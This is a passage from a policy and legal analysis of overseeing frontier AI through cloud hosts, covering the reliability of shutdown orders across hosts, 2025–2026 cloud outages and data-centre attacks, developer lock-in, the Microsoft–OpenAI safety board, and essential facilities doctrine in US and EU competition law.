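A stop order fails if any host keeps the model running, but the service goes down completely only if every host does. If hosts fail independently, four hosts would each have to carry out the order about 98.7% of the time to be as reliable as one host that does so 95% of the time.

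These figures somewhat exaggerate both effects. If three of four equal hosts stop the model, it loses three-quarters of its capacity, which may prevent most of the harm. A partial shutdown would not help much against an attacker who needs only one working copy. Likewise, a developer with four hosts would have at least one down for about 14 days a year, and its customers would notice if the other three had no spare machines.

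### Why hosts do not always fail separately

If a shared cause took down every host 0.1% of the time, the model would be unavailable for almost nine hours a year, whether it had four hosts or ten. Without the shared cause, four hosts would be down together for less than a second a year. So a developer with a few hosts gains more by removing shared causes of failure than by adding another host.

The developer is one such cause. In June 2026, a single order to Anthropic removed Fable 5 from every cloud that sold it. A faulty update from a developer could do the same. Clouds owned by different companies may also depend on the same network links. Seventeen submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Damage to several of them could slow or cut off services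 from more than one cloud. One host's failure can also cause another's if customers move to the second host faster than it can add machines.

Shared control makes a model easier to stop, however. Suppose the developer can withdraw its model from every host and obeys an order in time with probability 0.95. The authority would need the hosts to act only in the remaining 5% of cases. If their chances of success are the same as before and independent of the developer's, the order succeeds in 99.75% of cases with one host:

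0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975

With four hosts it succeeds in about 99.1% of cases:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.81 ≈ 0.991

The advantage of one host falls from 14 percentage points to less than one. The June order went through the developer, and the hosts followed within hours. If the developer had refused, or had lost control of its systems, the authority would have needed every host to cooperate. A single host is therefore most useful to an overseer when the developer cannot or will not act.

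### Two cloud outages in October 2025

Amazon's cloud had a serious outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, which lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes according to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. It began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Software finds an internet service by looking up its address in a directory called DNS, and Amazon used an automated program to keep DynamoDB's addresses up to date.

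Amazon ran three copies of this program in separate groups of data centres, so that one could fail safely. One copy fell behind and replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. None of the copies could repair the mistake, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The copies were in different places but could all change the same list, so they were much less independent than they looked.

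Amazon restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then other systems had a backlog they could not clear, and customers had trouble starting new machines until the following afternoon. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reported that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had problems. The network company Ookla received more than 17 million reports of trouble at 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

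Rented machines that were already running stayed up. A model on them might have kept answering if it did not need one of the broken services. But Amazon's normal controls were unreliable. Some customers could not sign in to the control panel, even for other regions, and for almost three hours they could not open a support case. One of the affected systems also ensures that commands such as "shut down" take effect. An outage like this could leave a model running while making it harder to stop by the usual means, although the host could still cut the power.

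Nine days after Amazon's outage, on the afternoon of 29 October, an accidental configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure for eight hours and 20 minutes, going by the times in Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025). The change was to Azure Front Door, a network that carries traffic between users and online services. The Stack reported that Microsoft's status page showed a critical problem in every region of the world. At least 20 Azure services had trouble, including the control portal and the system that checks users' identities. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* lists an airline, an airport and a large telecoms company among the customers affected, and describes the outage as less disruptive than Amazon's.

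Renting machines in several Azure regions would not have protected a customer from the outage if all its traffic went through Azure's Front Door network. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that this kind of network sends traffic over a single private backbone under unified control, instead of the several independent networks it might otherwise cross. A mistake in managing that backbone could therefore spread worldwide.

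The two outages are good evidence for having a second cloud. They did not overlap, so a service that could run on either cloud could have moved to Azure during the first and to Amazon during the second. OpenAI could not have done this with its API, which its contract still tied to Azure. The outages also suggest that the illustrative downtime of 1% is high for a large cloud. Even if Amazon's whole cloud had been down for those 14 and a half hours, that would have been only 0.17% of the year.

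### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and striking close to a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn reported that the strikes disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. He described them as probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in a war.

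Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, which uses Amazon's cloud for some work, including running Claude for some intelligence tasks. Amazon declined to comment on that explanation. Civilian customers lost service, but it is not known whether the strikes disrupted any military work. A bank that shares a cloud provider with a military can be exposed to attacks by that military's enemies, and the risk grows as important work concentrates at the same sites.

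The damage lasted far longer than either outage. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline more than six months later. The UAE region has three "availability zones", groups of data centres that Amazon keeps apart so that one can fail without the others. Amazon announced in September that it could not recover data customers had stored only in one of those zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concluded that separate zones offer limited protection when an attacker can destroy several sites in the same region.

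Most customers had restored their work in other regions, from backups or from data they could still copy. They needed a copy in another place, but not necessarily with another company. A developer with a single host could therefore survive an attack like this if the host had sites far enough apart. Distant sites would have helped much less in the Azure outage, when the same fault reached every region.

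An AI developer that lost its machines would probably find it harder to replace them than to preserve its model. It can keep copies of the weights in several places, but it needs thousands of free chips to serve its customers from a new site. A backup host with no spare chips could store the model but not run it for customers.

### What keeps a developer on one cloud

A developer may be legally free to leave a cloud but find it too expensive. The best-known expense is the fee clouds have often charged for moving data out, although EU law is phasing out charges for switching providers. A developer that spends billions on computing could easily afford this fee. At an illustrative price of five cents a gigabyte, moving ten petabytes of training data and customer records would cost $500,000, and moving two terabytes of weights would cost $100. The fees matter more to smaller businesses that use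 the model and keep years of records on the same cloud.

Chip-specific software is a more serious obstacle for developers. Much of a frontier developer's code controls how each chip does its calculations and how thousands of chips divide the work. Code written for Nvidia's processors may not run on Google's or Amazon's chips, or may run slowly until engineers rewrite it. If the first version ran at half the intended speed, the developer would need twice as many chips to serve the same customers. Engineers would also have to check that the model still behaved the same way, since small differences in rounding can change its answers. Anthropic, whose software already runs on several kinds of chip, can move more easily than most developers.

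Prepaid commitments can keep a developer on a cloud even when another is cheaper. Much of the $10 billion that Microsoft committed to OpenAI in 2023 came as cloud computing instead of cash, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI could spend that part only with Microsoft.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion of such credit left, and a rival cloud offers the same computing for $800 million. To switch, the developer would have to pay the $800 million in cash and leave the credit unused. Contracts with minimum payments, such as Anthropic's, have a similar effect.

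Lock-in gives a regulator more power over a developer through the developer's cloud host, because the developer cannot easily replace machines the host cuts off. But the host can use the same power for its own purposes. A developer that cannot easily leave may also have to stay with a host whose security is poor.

### When the overseer depends on the model

Dependence on one supplier can also limit a government's ability to act. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that, until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The Pentagon therefore had one supplier for this work, whether or not a contract required it. Even after naming Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it planned to keep using Claude during the six-month phase-out.

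In Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026), a defence official said the change would be slow because the military had spent hundreds of hours training Claude, and a model already used with a command's combat data would probably outperform a new one. Parts of US Central Command used Claude in the war against Iran, which began the day after Hegseth announced the designation. In the same article, the lawyer Anthony Kuhn took the six months of continued use as a sign that Hegseth had not identified a real sabotage risk.

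By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported its announcement that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Up to a third of the workflows may therefore still have depended on Anthropic three and a half months after the designation.

The case is limited evidence about safety regulation. The Pentagon was a customer trying to remove limits on how it could use a model, and its dependence did not stop it from punishing the supplier. The defence official said Central Command had many AI tools and that losing Claude would not affect operations. Still, the Pentagon allowed six months to remove software it had called a threat to national security. A regulator that wanted to shut down a model used by hospitals, banks or its own staff would face similar pressure to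 wait, and a dangerous model might cause harm in less than six months.

Running Claude on a second classified cloud would not have solved the Pentagon's problem, because the Pentagon would still have depended on Anthropic. It needed a second model that its staff already knew how to use.

### Is an exclusive partner a good second check?

An exclusive host knows the developer well and can refuse to run a model it considers unsafe. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use this position through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Their teams gave the board written evidence of the risks and what they had done about them, including results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Microsoft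 then did its own review of the finished product.

In principle, this gave the public two checks before any government required them. Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a less flattering account in a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024. He said that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. The board later learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

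Microsoft denied this at the time. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier paper, which named the joint board as the reviewer, unless the companies had changed the board's name or form in the meantime.

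Microsoft changed its account after an investigation by *The New Yorker* in April 2026. It confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam. The investigation also found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without the safety board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a meeting in which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft's admission confirms that the model was GPT-4, but the claim that the company bypassed the safety board still rests mainly on reporting by journalists and accounts from former OpenAI employees.

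Microsoft had strong reasons to move quickly, because it wanted GPT-4 for its own search engine and had invested in OpenAI. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into a Bing chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. In this case the host, which was supposed to provide a second check, was less cautious than the developer and wanted to release the model sooner.

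OpenAI may also have tried to avoid a review. Its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers did not think a new model needed to go to the safety board. She said this was false, AI Directory reported. Her testimony is one participant's account, but it points to the same weakness as the Indian test. Either company could avoid the board by not submitting a model, and outsiders had little chance of finding out.

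Microsoft stood to gain from overlooking problems in GPT-4, but a partner without exclusive rights can have a reason to exaggerate a model's problems. Amazon may have had one when it reported Fable 5's flaw to the government. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and Roytburg reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. But analysts she interviewed thought that Amazon, as a competitor, might not mind seeing Anthropic stumble. Whatever the host's interests, a regulator that relied on a single host would have little to compare its report with.

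## Could frontier compute or a model API count as an essential facility?

A company that a cloud provider or AI developer refuses to serve could ask a court to order access under the essential facilities doctrine. Under this rule in competition law, a dominant company must sometimes share an input its rivals cannot do without. In late 2026, such a claim would probably fail in the United States, whether for computing power or a model API. It would have a better chance in the European Union, but only against a company that is dominant in its market.

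### How American courts built the doctrine

American courts developed the essential facilities doctrine over about seventy years, but the Supreme Court then declined to endorse it in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). The doctrine began with *Terminal Railroad*, a case about a group of railway companies that by 1912 controlled the bridges and terminals trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court required the group to admit other railways on reasonable terms. Courts treat this kind of joint action more strictly than one company's choice of customers.

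*Otter Tail* (1973) extended the duty to a single company. Otter Tail Power sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns tried to set up their own utilities, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. It already carried power for other customers, so the towns were asking for an existing service. The Supreme Court ruled against the company.

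A federal appeals court first named the doctrine in *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), according to Project DISCO, a technology industry blog. Washington's football team had a stadium lease that barred the landlord from renting to any other professional football team, which kept out a promoter who wanted to start a rival team. Of the early cases, *Hecht* is the closest to an exclusive compute contract, because a tenant's lease closed the stadium to others.

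The standard test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), in which AT&T appealed against a $1.8 billion judgment. MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. To win such a case, a company must prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
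3. The monopolist denies the competitor use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup* gives an alternative fourth element, that the monopolist has no legitimate business reason to refuse access. This version leaves more room for a safety argument, because access can be dangerous even when it is feasible.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) depended on why a company stopped cooperating with a smaller rival. The company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It demanded a growing share of the proceeds and then cancelled the ticket. The smaller company offered, in effect, to buy the larger company's tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused. The Court upheld a verdict for the smaller company because the jury could have concluded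 that the larger one gave up profitable sales to weaken its rival.

### Trinko and Areeda's objection

A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network in New York with competitors, but in 1999 many of the competitors' orders went unfilled. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under antitrust law.

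The Supreme Court ruled for Verizon. Unlike the ski company, Verizon had never chosen to deal with its rivals, and the services they wanted were not on sale to the public. The Court wrote that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it". It also said the doctrine "serves no purpose" where access already exists, as it did here under the 1996 law.

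The court had two main worries about forced sharing. First, it may reduce investment, both by the company that must share its facility and by the rival that can use it. Second, judges would have to set prices and quantities, which they do badly. On the second point, the court quoted the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, who had called the doctrine an epithet that needed limiting principles. He argued that judges should order a company to deal only if they could give clear reasons for the duty and realistically oversee it.

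His objection applies strongly to AI computing. A judge who ordered a cloud provider to share a cluster would have to set the price, the number and generation of chips, the speed of the network between them, and who waits when the cluster is full. The judge might have to revise all these terms whenever the provider installed new chips.

Lower courts can still apply the essential facilities doctrine after *Trinko*, but the decision made it very hard to use. In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), Hovenkamp calls the current American standard for refusals to deal "virtually impossible to satisfy". He would replace it with two standards because he thinks courts conflate two economically different kinds of refusal.

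### How EU law relaxed its test

EU law has no separate essential facilities rule. EU courts treat some refusals to grant access as an abuse of a dominant position, which Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits. The courts tightened the conditions for finding such an abuse until 2004 and have mostly relaxed them since.

| Case | What the company refused | What the ruling added or relaxed |
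|---|---|---|
| *Magill* (1995) | Broadcasters would not license their programme listings to a weekly television guide | Refusing to license intellectual property can be an abuse in exceptional cases, such as when it blocks a new product |
| *Bronner* (1998) | A newspaper publisher would not let a smaller rival use its home-delivery network | Access must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute |
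| *IMS Health* (2004) | A data company would not license its system of sales areas for reporting on German pharmacies | The *Magill* conditions must all be met, and the rival must plan more than a copy of the owner's product |
| *Microsoft* (2007) | Microsoft would not disclose what rivals' servers needed to work with Windows | Holding back technical development can be enough, even without one specific new product |
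| *Android Auto* (2025) | Google would not connect another company's app to its car display system | Access need not be indispensable if the owner built the platform for others to use |

The strict test requires that the input be indispensable, that the refusal be likely to eliminate competition in the market that depends on it, and that the owner have no objective justification. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues that the court relaxed these conditions considerably in *Microsoft*. The judges also noted that companies in the industry normally shared interoperability information. Microsoft had done so itself until it was established in the server market.

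The *Android Auto* case began in 2018, when the energy company Enel asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding and booking charging stations, work on car screens. Google refused, first because it had no template for that kind of app, and later because of security and the cost of making one. In 2021 the Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

JuicePass worked on an ordinary phone, so access to the car screen was hardly indispensable. The Italian authority had tried to fit the case to *Bronner* by finding that drivers had no convenient and safe alternative at the wheel, according to *Android Auto (C-233/23)* by Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the European Commission's legal service giving his personal view. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this unnecessary. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that a refusal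 can be an abuse if the owner built the platform for third parties as well as itself and access would make the app more attractive.

The court reasoned that ordering a platform to admit one more outsider does not fundamentally change its economics if it already serves outsiders. Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025) notes that a rival like Enel can win its case even if it grew without access, but its growth may also be evidence that the refusal did no harm.

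### Three candidates

The table applies both tests to a large cloud's AI clusters, the API of a leading model, and an exclusive licence to a model.

| Element | AI clusters | Model API | Exclusive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: monopoly control | Unlikely, since several clouds compete | Unlikely, since several developers sell strong models | Only if the model has no close rival |
| US: a competitor cannot duplicate it | Not met for the largest developers | Not met while similar models are on sale | Not met while similar models are available to license |
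| US: denial of use | Sometimes, by refusal or a low place in the queue | Yes, when a developer cuts off a rival | Yes, for everyone except the licensee |
| US: access is feasible | Only if chips are free | Usually | Yes, but a new host would need the weights |
| EU: dominance | Doubtful | Doubtful, though closer | Depends on the model |
| EU: indispensability | Perhaps not needed where the cloud already rents to outsiders | Probably not needed | Probably needed |
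| EU: harm to competition | Possible in a shortage | Possible for apps that compete with the developer's own | Weak if rivals can offer other models |
| EU: new product or technical development | Not relevant to renting machines | Plausible for a new kind of app | Weak for simple resale |
| EU: no objective justification | Depends on spare capacity | Depends on the reason for refusing | Depends partly on the security of the weights |

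The case for treating clusters as essential is weakest for the developers that use most of them. Anthropic rents from four large suppliers and is setting up its own sites, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI built Colossus 1 when it was a relative newcomer and not yet part of SpaceX. A start-up could not do either, but the court in *Bronner* considered whether a second delivery network would be viable for a newspaper about as large as the dominant one, not whether the smallest rival could afford one. By that measure, other companies have already duplicated the big clouds' clusters.

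EU judges would also have to decide how broadly *Android Auto* applies. Google built some of its machines to rent out and uses others for Gemini. The ruling might cover the machines it rents out, but *Bronner* would more naturally apply to those it keeps for itself. It is unclear whether a ruling about connecting software to a platform would extend to physical capacity, which two customers cannot use at once.

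A model API fits the European test better, because developers sell it for others to build on. The main obstacle is proving that a developer is dominant. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs in 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. American courts rarely find a monopoly below a 50% share. The European Commission has generally considered dominance unlikely below 40%, so Anthropic's share was only just high enough to make a European case plausible.

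The best test case so far is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran mainly on Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to some Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritizing lasting partnerships because its capacity was limited. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

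Windsurf's position resembles that of the smaller ski company. Anthropic ended a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship while it kept selling the same product to others. It also had its own coding tool, Claude Code. But Windsurf later offered its users more than 20 models from several developers, so it could hardly have proved that Claude was essential. An American court would probably have dismissed an essential facilities claim for that reason. A European court might have considered Anthropic's motive if it had first found the company dominant.

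An exclusive licence raises a different legal problem from a refusal to deal because two companies agree to it. A 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report, later withdrawn, separated outright refusals from conditions such as exclusivity, which the department thought antitrust law should judge by their effects on competition. A cloud provider that objected to Microsoft's old exclusive licence from OpenAI would therefore have done better to challenge the agreement than to argue that GPT-4 was an essential facility.

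Unlike an ordinary API customer, the cloud would also have needed the model's weights, because it wanted to host the model itself. Closed developers share weights with very few companies, and in this respect the weights resemble the parts of Verizon's network that were not on sale to the public. The European rules on intellectual property are another obstacle for a cloud that only wants to resell the same model. Amazon would have had a better argument for its stateful service, because that service offered customers something Azure's ordinary API did not.

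### Does a shortage make computing essential?

Having a choice of suppliers does little to help a start-up if none of them has spare chips. Even Anthropic, which already used several clouds, ran short in early 2026. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation found that one large cloud provider gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve a developer it had partnered with.

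But a general shortage also weakens the claim against any one cloud. If no supplier has free chips, the main bottleneck is probably in making chips or connecting sites to power, and a court order to one cloud would not speed up either. It would only move chips from one customer to another, whereas a telephone network can usually carry one more competitor's calls without disconnecting anyone.

Dividing the chips fairly would be hard. For example, a cloud might have 90,000 free chips while three developers each want 45,000 for 60 days. This example assumes that each job speeds up in proportion to its chips, which is only roughly true of real training. If a judge gives each developer 30,000 chips, all three finish on day 90. If the cloud serves two of them in full and then gives all its chips to the third, the first two finish on day 60 and the third still finishes on day 90. Equal shares would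 treat the developers alike, but would delay two of them by 30 days without helping the third finish sooner.

European judges have allowed dominant companies some freedom to ration. In 1978 the Court of Justice accepted that BP could put its regular customers ahead of an occasional one during the 1973–74 oil shortage. It later ruled in *Lelos* that a dominant drug company could not simply stop supplying wholesalers who exported its medicines. As Arnold & Porter explain, the company could still limit their orders to keep enough medicine for patients in Greece. A cloud provider with a real shortage could probably defend a similar limit, but its defence would be weaker if it kept chips idle or favoured a developer it partly owned.

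The existence of several suppliers is good evidence against a monopoly, and it is probably decisive for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that a small developer can get a large cluster this year. The essential facilities doctrine does little for that developer, because it addresses one owner's refusal to give access, not a shortage across the market.

### The case for utility-style duties

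Some scholars accept that antitrust suits are a poor way to open AI infrastructure and want legislators to set access duties in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, draw on the law of railways, electricity and telephones. They argue that chips and cloud computing are highly concentrated, and that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes fast.

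Their strongest measure is structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they would have no reason to favour their own cargo. A similar rule could separate cloud computing from models and applications. Google could then rent out machines or develop Gemini, but not both.

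Narechania and Sitaraman's second option is equal access. A cloud provider could keep its own models but would have to treat other developers as it treats itself, with public and uniform prices. Regulators could apply the same duty to chip makers and model APIs, and could also set rates. Equal access is harder to enforce than separation because someone has to compare the service each customer gets. A start-up that suspects unfair treatment may also be afraid to report the company it depends on.

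They would add rules to make switching easier, such as one requiring a common API that lets an application send requests to a different developer's model. They also favour a public cloud that would compete with private ones.

*AI Neutrality* applies the equal-access idea to models. Its draft law would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions. A developer could still charge more for faster service, but it could not favour companies it had invested in, give them priority when computing capacity ran short, or use private information about an app to compete with it. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Harvey, a legal software company in which OpenAI's start-up fund has invested. OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups that use its models.

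These rules would not require proof that a company was a monopolist or that its model was indispensable. They would also work faster than litigation. Enel first asked for access in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025.

The main factual dispute is whether any company's lead will last. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or surpassed American developers' models with far fewer resources. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, found signs of intense and lasting competition and recommended intervention only at particular chokepoints, such as access to users' own data.

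Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can do as much damage as one long one. A developer that leads for a year can win customers in coding or legal software, and may keep them after a competitor releases a better model. This is plausible, but Windsurf could switch between models, and rapid changes in market share suggest that many other customers could too. The evidence for utility duties is stronger at the cloud layer, where minimum payments and specialised software make leaving expensive.

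### Does forced sharing weaken investment?

Zapata Sevilla wants judges to keep a strict standard for access to general-purpose models, even though he expects that market to become concentrated. He argues that large technology companies take real risks, and that counting only their successes is misleading. Microsoft lost money on Windows Phone, for example, and Google's social network failed. If competitors could demand access to every successful model, developers would have less reason to invest in models that might fail.

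The effect of a sharing order on investment depends on the price of access. Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion and has a 50% chance of earning $24 billion and a 50% chance of earning nothing. It earns $12 billion on average, so it is worth building. If a sharing order would cut earnings in the successful case to $18 billion, the average would fall to $9 billion and the cluster would no longer be worth building. To break even on average, the company would need an access price that left it at least $20 billion in the successful case. A regulator that looked only at a cluster that had succeeded might overlook the risk of failure and consider $18 billion a generous return on $10 billion.

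Supporters of access have several replies. Utility regulators normally allow a reasonable return on capital, and *Android Auto* lets the owner charge a fair price and make some profit. Large technology companies can pay for risky projects with profits from older businesses. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the Supreme Court for treating the pursuit of monopoly profits as the driver of innovation and therefore deferring too readily to monopolists' decisions about whom to serve.

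The argument that forced sharing discourages investment is weakest for a cloud provider that already rents its machines to outsiders at a market price, because a customer it had to serve at that price would bring in about as much as any other. The argument is much stronger against a duty to hand over model weights, because a competitor could then sell the model without having paid to train it.

Legislated duties of access also affect antitrust claims differently in the United States and Europe. In *Trinko*, the regulators' power to enforce sharing was a reason for antitrust courts not to intervene. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), a similar duty made an abuse easier to prove in Europe, because the company could no longer choose freely whether to deal. Zapata Sevilla counts this as a reason not to write access rules for AI models in advance. A neutrality law would probably replace most essential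 facilities claims in the United States, but it could add to them in the EU.

### What a duty to deal does to oversight

The essential facilities doctrine gives a rival the right to use a facility but doesn't let a regulator inspect it. A developer that won access to a cluster would not have to disclose its training runs, and neither the cloud provider nor the court would have to test the resulting model. If the order covered model weights, they would also be stored with another host, which a regulator would have to monitor and which could be attacked by thieves.

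Structural separation might help oversight indirectly. A cloud provider that owned no models and no shares in developers would have less reason to hide a partner's violations or exaggerate a competitor's, though it would still want to keep a customer that paid billions of dollars a year.

A duty to deal could also weaken a host's power to refuse service, which is central to the plan for overseeing AI through cloud providers. The essential facilities doctrine would seldom protect a criminal, because it protects companies that compete with the facility's owner. Anthropic could close the account of someone planning a cyberattack without worrying about *MCI*. Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200 would not have raised such a claim either, since an intelligence unit does not compete with Azure.

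A refusal to supply compute is hardest to judge when the competitor asking for it may also be dangerous. Suppose a small developer asks a dominant cloud provider, which also sells its own models, for 50,000 chips to train a powerful model. The developer has no plan for testing the model or protecting its weights. Refusing may prevent real harm, and will certainly spare the provider some competition. A judge would have to decide how much evidence of danger to demand from a company that gains from refusing.

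Neutrality rules would apply more broadly than the essential facilities doctrine because they protect all similar customers. A developer that gave one bank access to its strongest model and refused another would need a reason for the difference. It could most easily defend safety conditions that it published in advance and applied to everyone, including its own products.

### When has safety justified a refusal?

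*Android Auto* is the clearest recent EU ruling on when a dominant company may refuse access to its platform. The company may refuse to connect an app if it proves that doing so would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Difficulty, expense and a lack of staff don't justify a permanent refusal, but they can justify a reasonable delay, as can regulatory constraints. The Court of Justice accepted security as a justification in principle and left the Italian court to apply the test to Google.

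This would probably cover a customer whose software threatened a cloud's other users or who tried to steal a model's weights. It less clearly covers a customer who used the service as intended but harmed people elsewhere, for example by running a model that helped someone design a pathogen, because the cloud's own systems would be unharmed.

An older European case suggests that judges may be sceptical of companies that act as safety regulators. Hilti, which makes nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, arguing that those nails were unsafe. The court rejected this defence in 1991 because Britain already had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and it was not a dominant company's job to remove products it considered dangerous. A court might reject a cloud provider's defence for the same reason if the provider refused to serve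 a competitor over untested AI risks. The provider could respond that no authority yet had the power to deal with those risks, but this argument would be stronger in the United States than under the EU AI Act.

American law offers less guidance on refusals by a single company, because few essential facilities claims get far enough for a judge to consider the company's justification. A safety concern could count as a legitimate business reason under the alternative version of the *MCI* test. Companies that jointly refuse a customer face more legal risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The same objection could apply to cloud providers that agreed to blacklist an unsafe developer, unless a law required them to.

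Ramzanali and Rajan would make exceptions to their neutrality rule for illegal activity, adversarial states, fraud and security risks. Their draft would let a provider refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary or placed on certain government security lists. It would also let the provider obey court orders and other laws. Under the draft, Anthropic could therefore have complied with the June 2026 directive.

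The draft is less successful on misuse. Read literally, it says only that the law does not require a provider to protect against malicious activity or security incidents, but a provider needs the law to permit that protection. Even with that correction, the exception might not let a provider refuse the developer who wants 50,000 chips and has no safety plan, because training an untested model may be neither malicious nor illegal.

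## What have competition authorities and courts done about cloud and AI deals?

Microsoft and OpenAI ended most of their exclusive terms in April 2026 without an order from any competition authority. American officials had studied such deals in detail, and British officials had decided that merger law did not cover them. The European Union had rules on leaving a cloud provider, but these rules do little to help a developer with multi-billion-dollar commitments. ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft over the exclusivity lost their antitrust claim.

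### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal documents. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's technology staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

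The companies' evidence went up to September 2024. Staff had to black out or anonymise much of it, so they often refer to "at least one" partnership without naming it. They did not assess whether the deals were legal.

| Partnership | Cloud's investment | Developer's promised spending on that cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact public figure |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
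| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These sums come from public reports and are small compared with Anthropic's commitments of late 2026. Even then, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. Staff called this circular spending, because much of the investment returns to the cloud provider as revenue. The provider therefore risks less than the size of its investment suggests. One provider noted internally that it could resell or use the machines it had built for its partner if the partner ran out of money.

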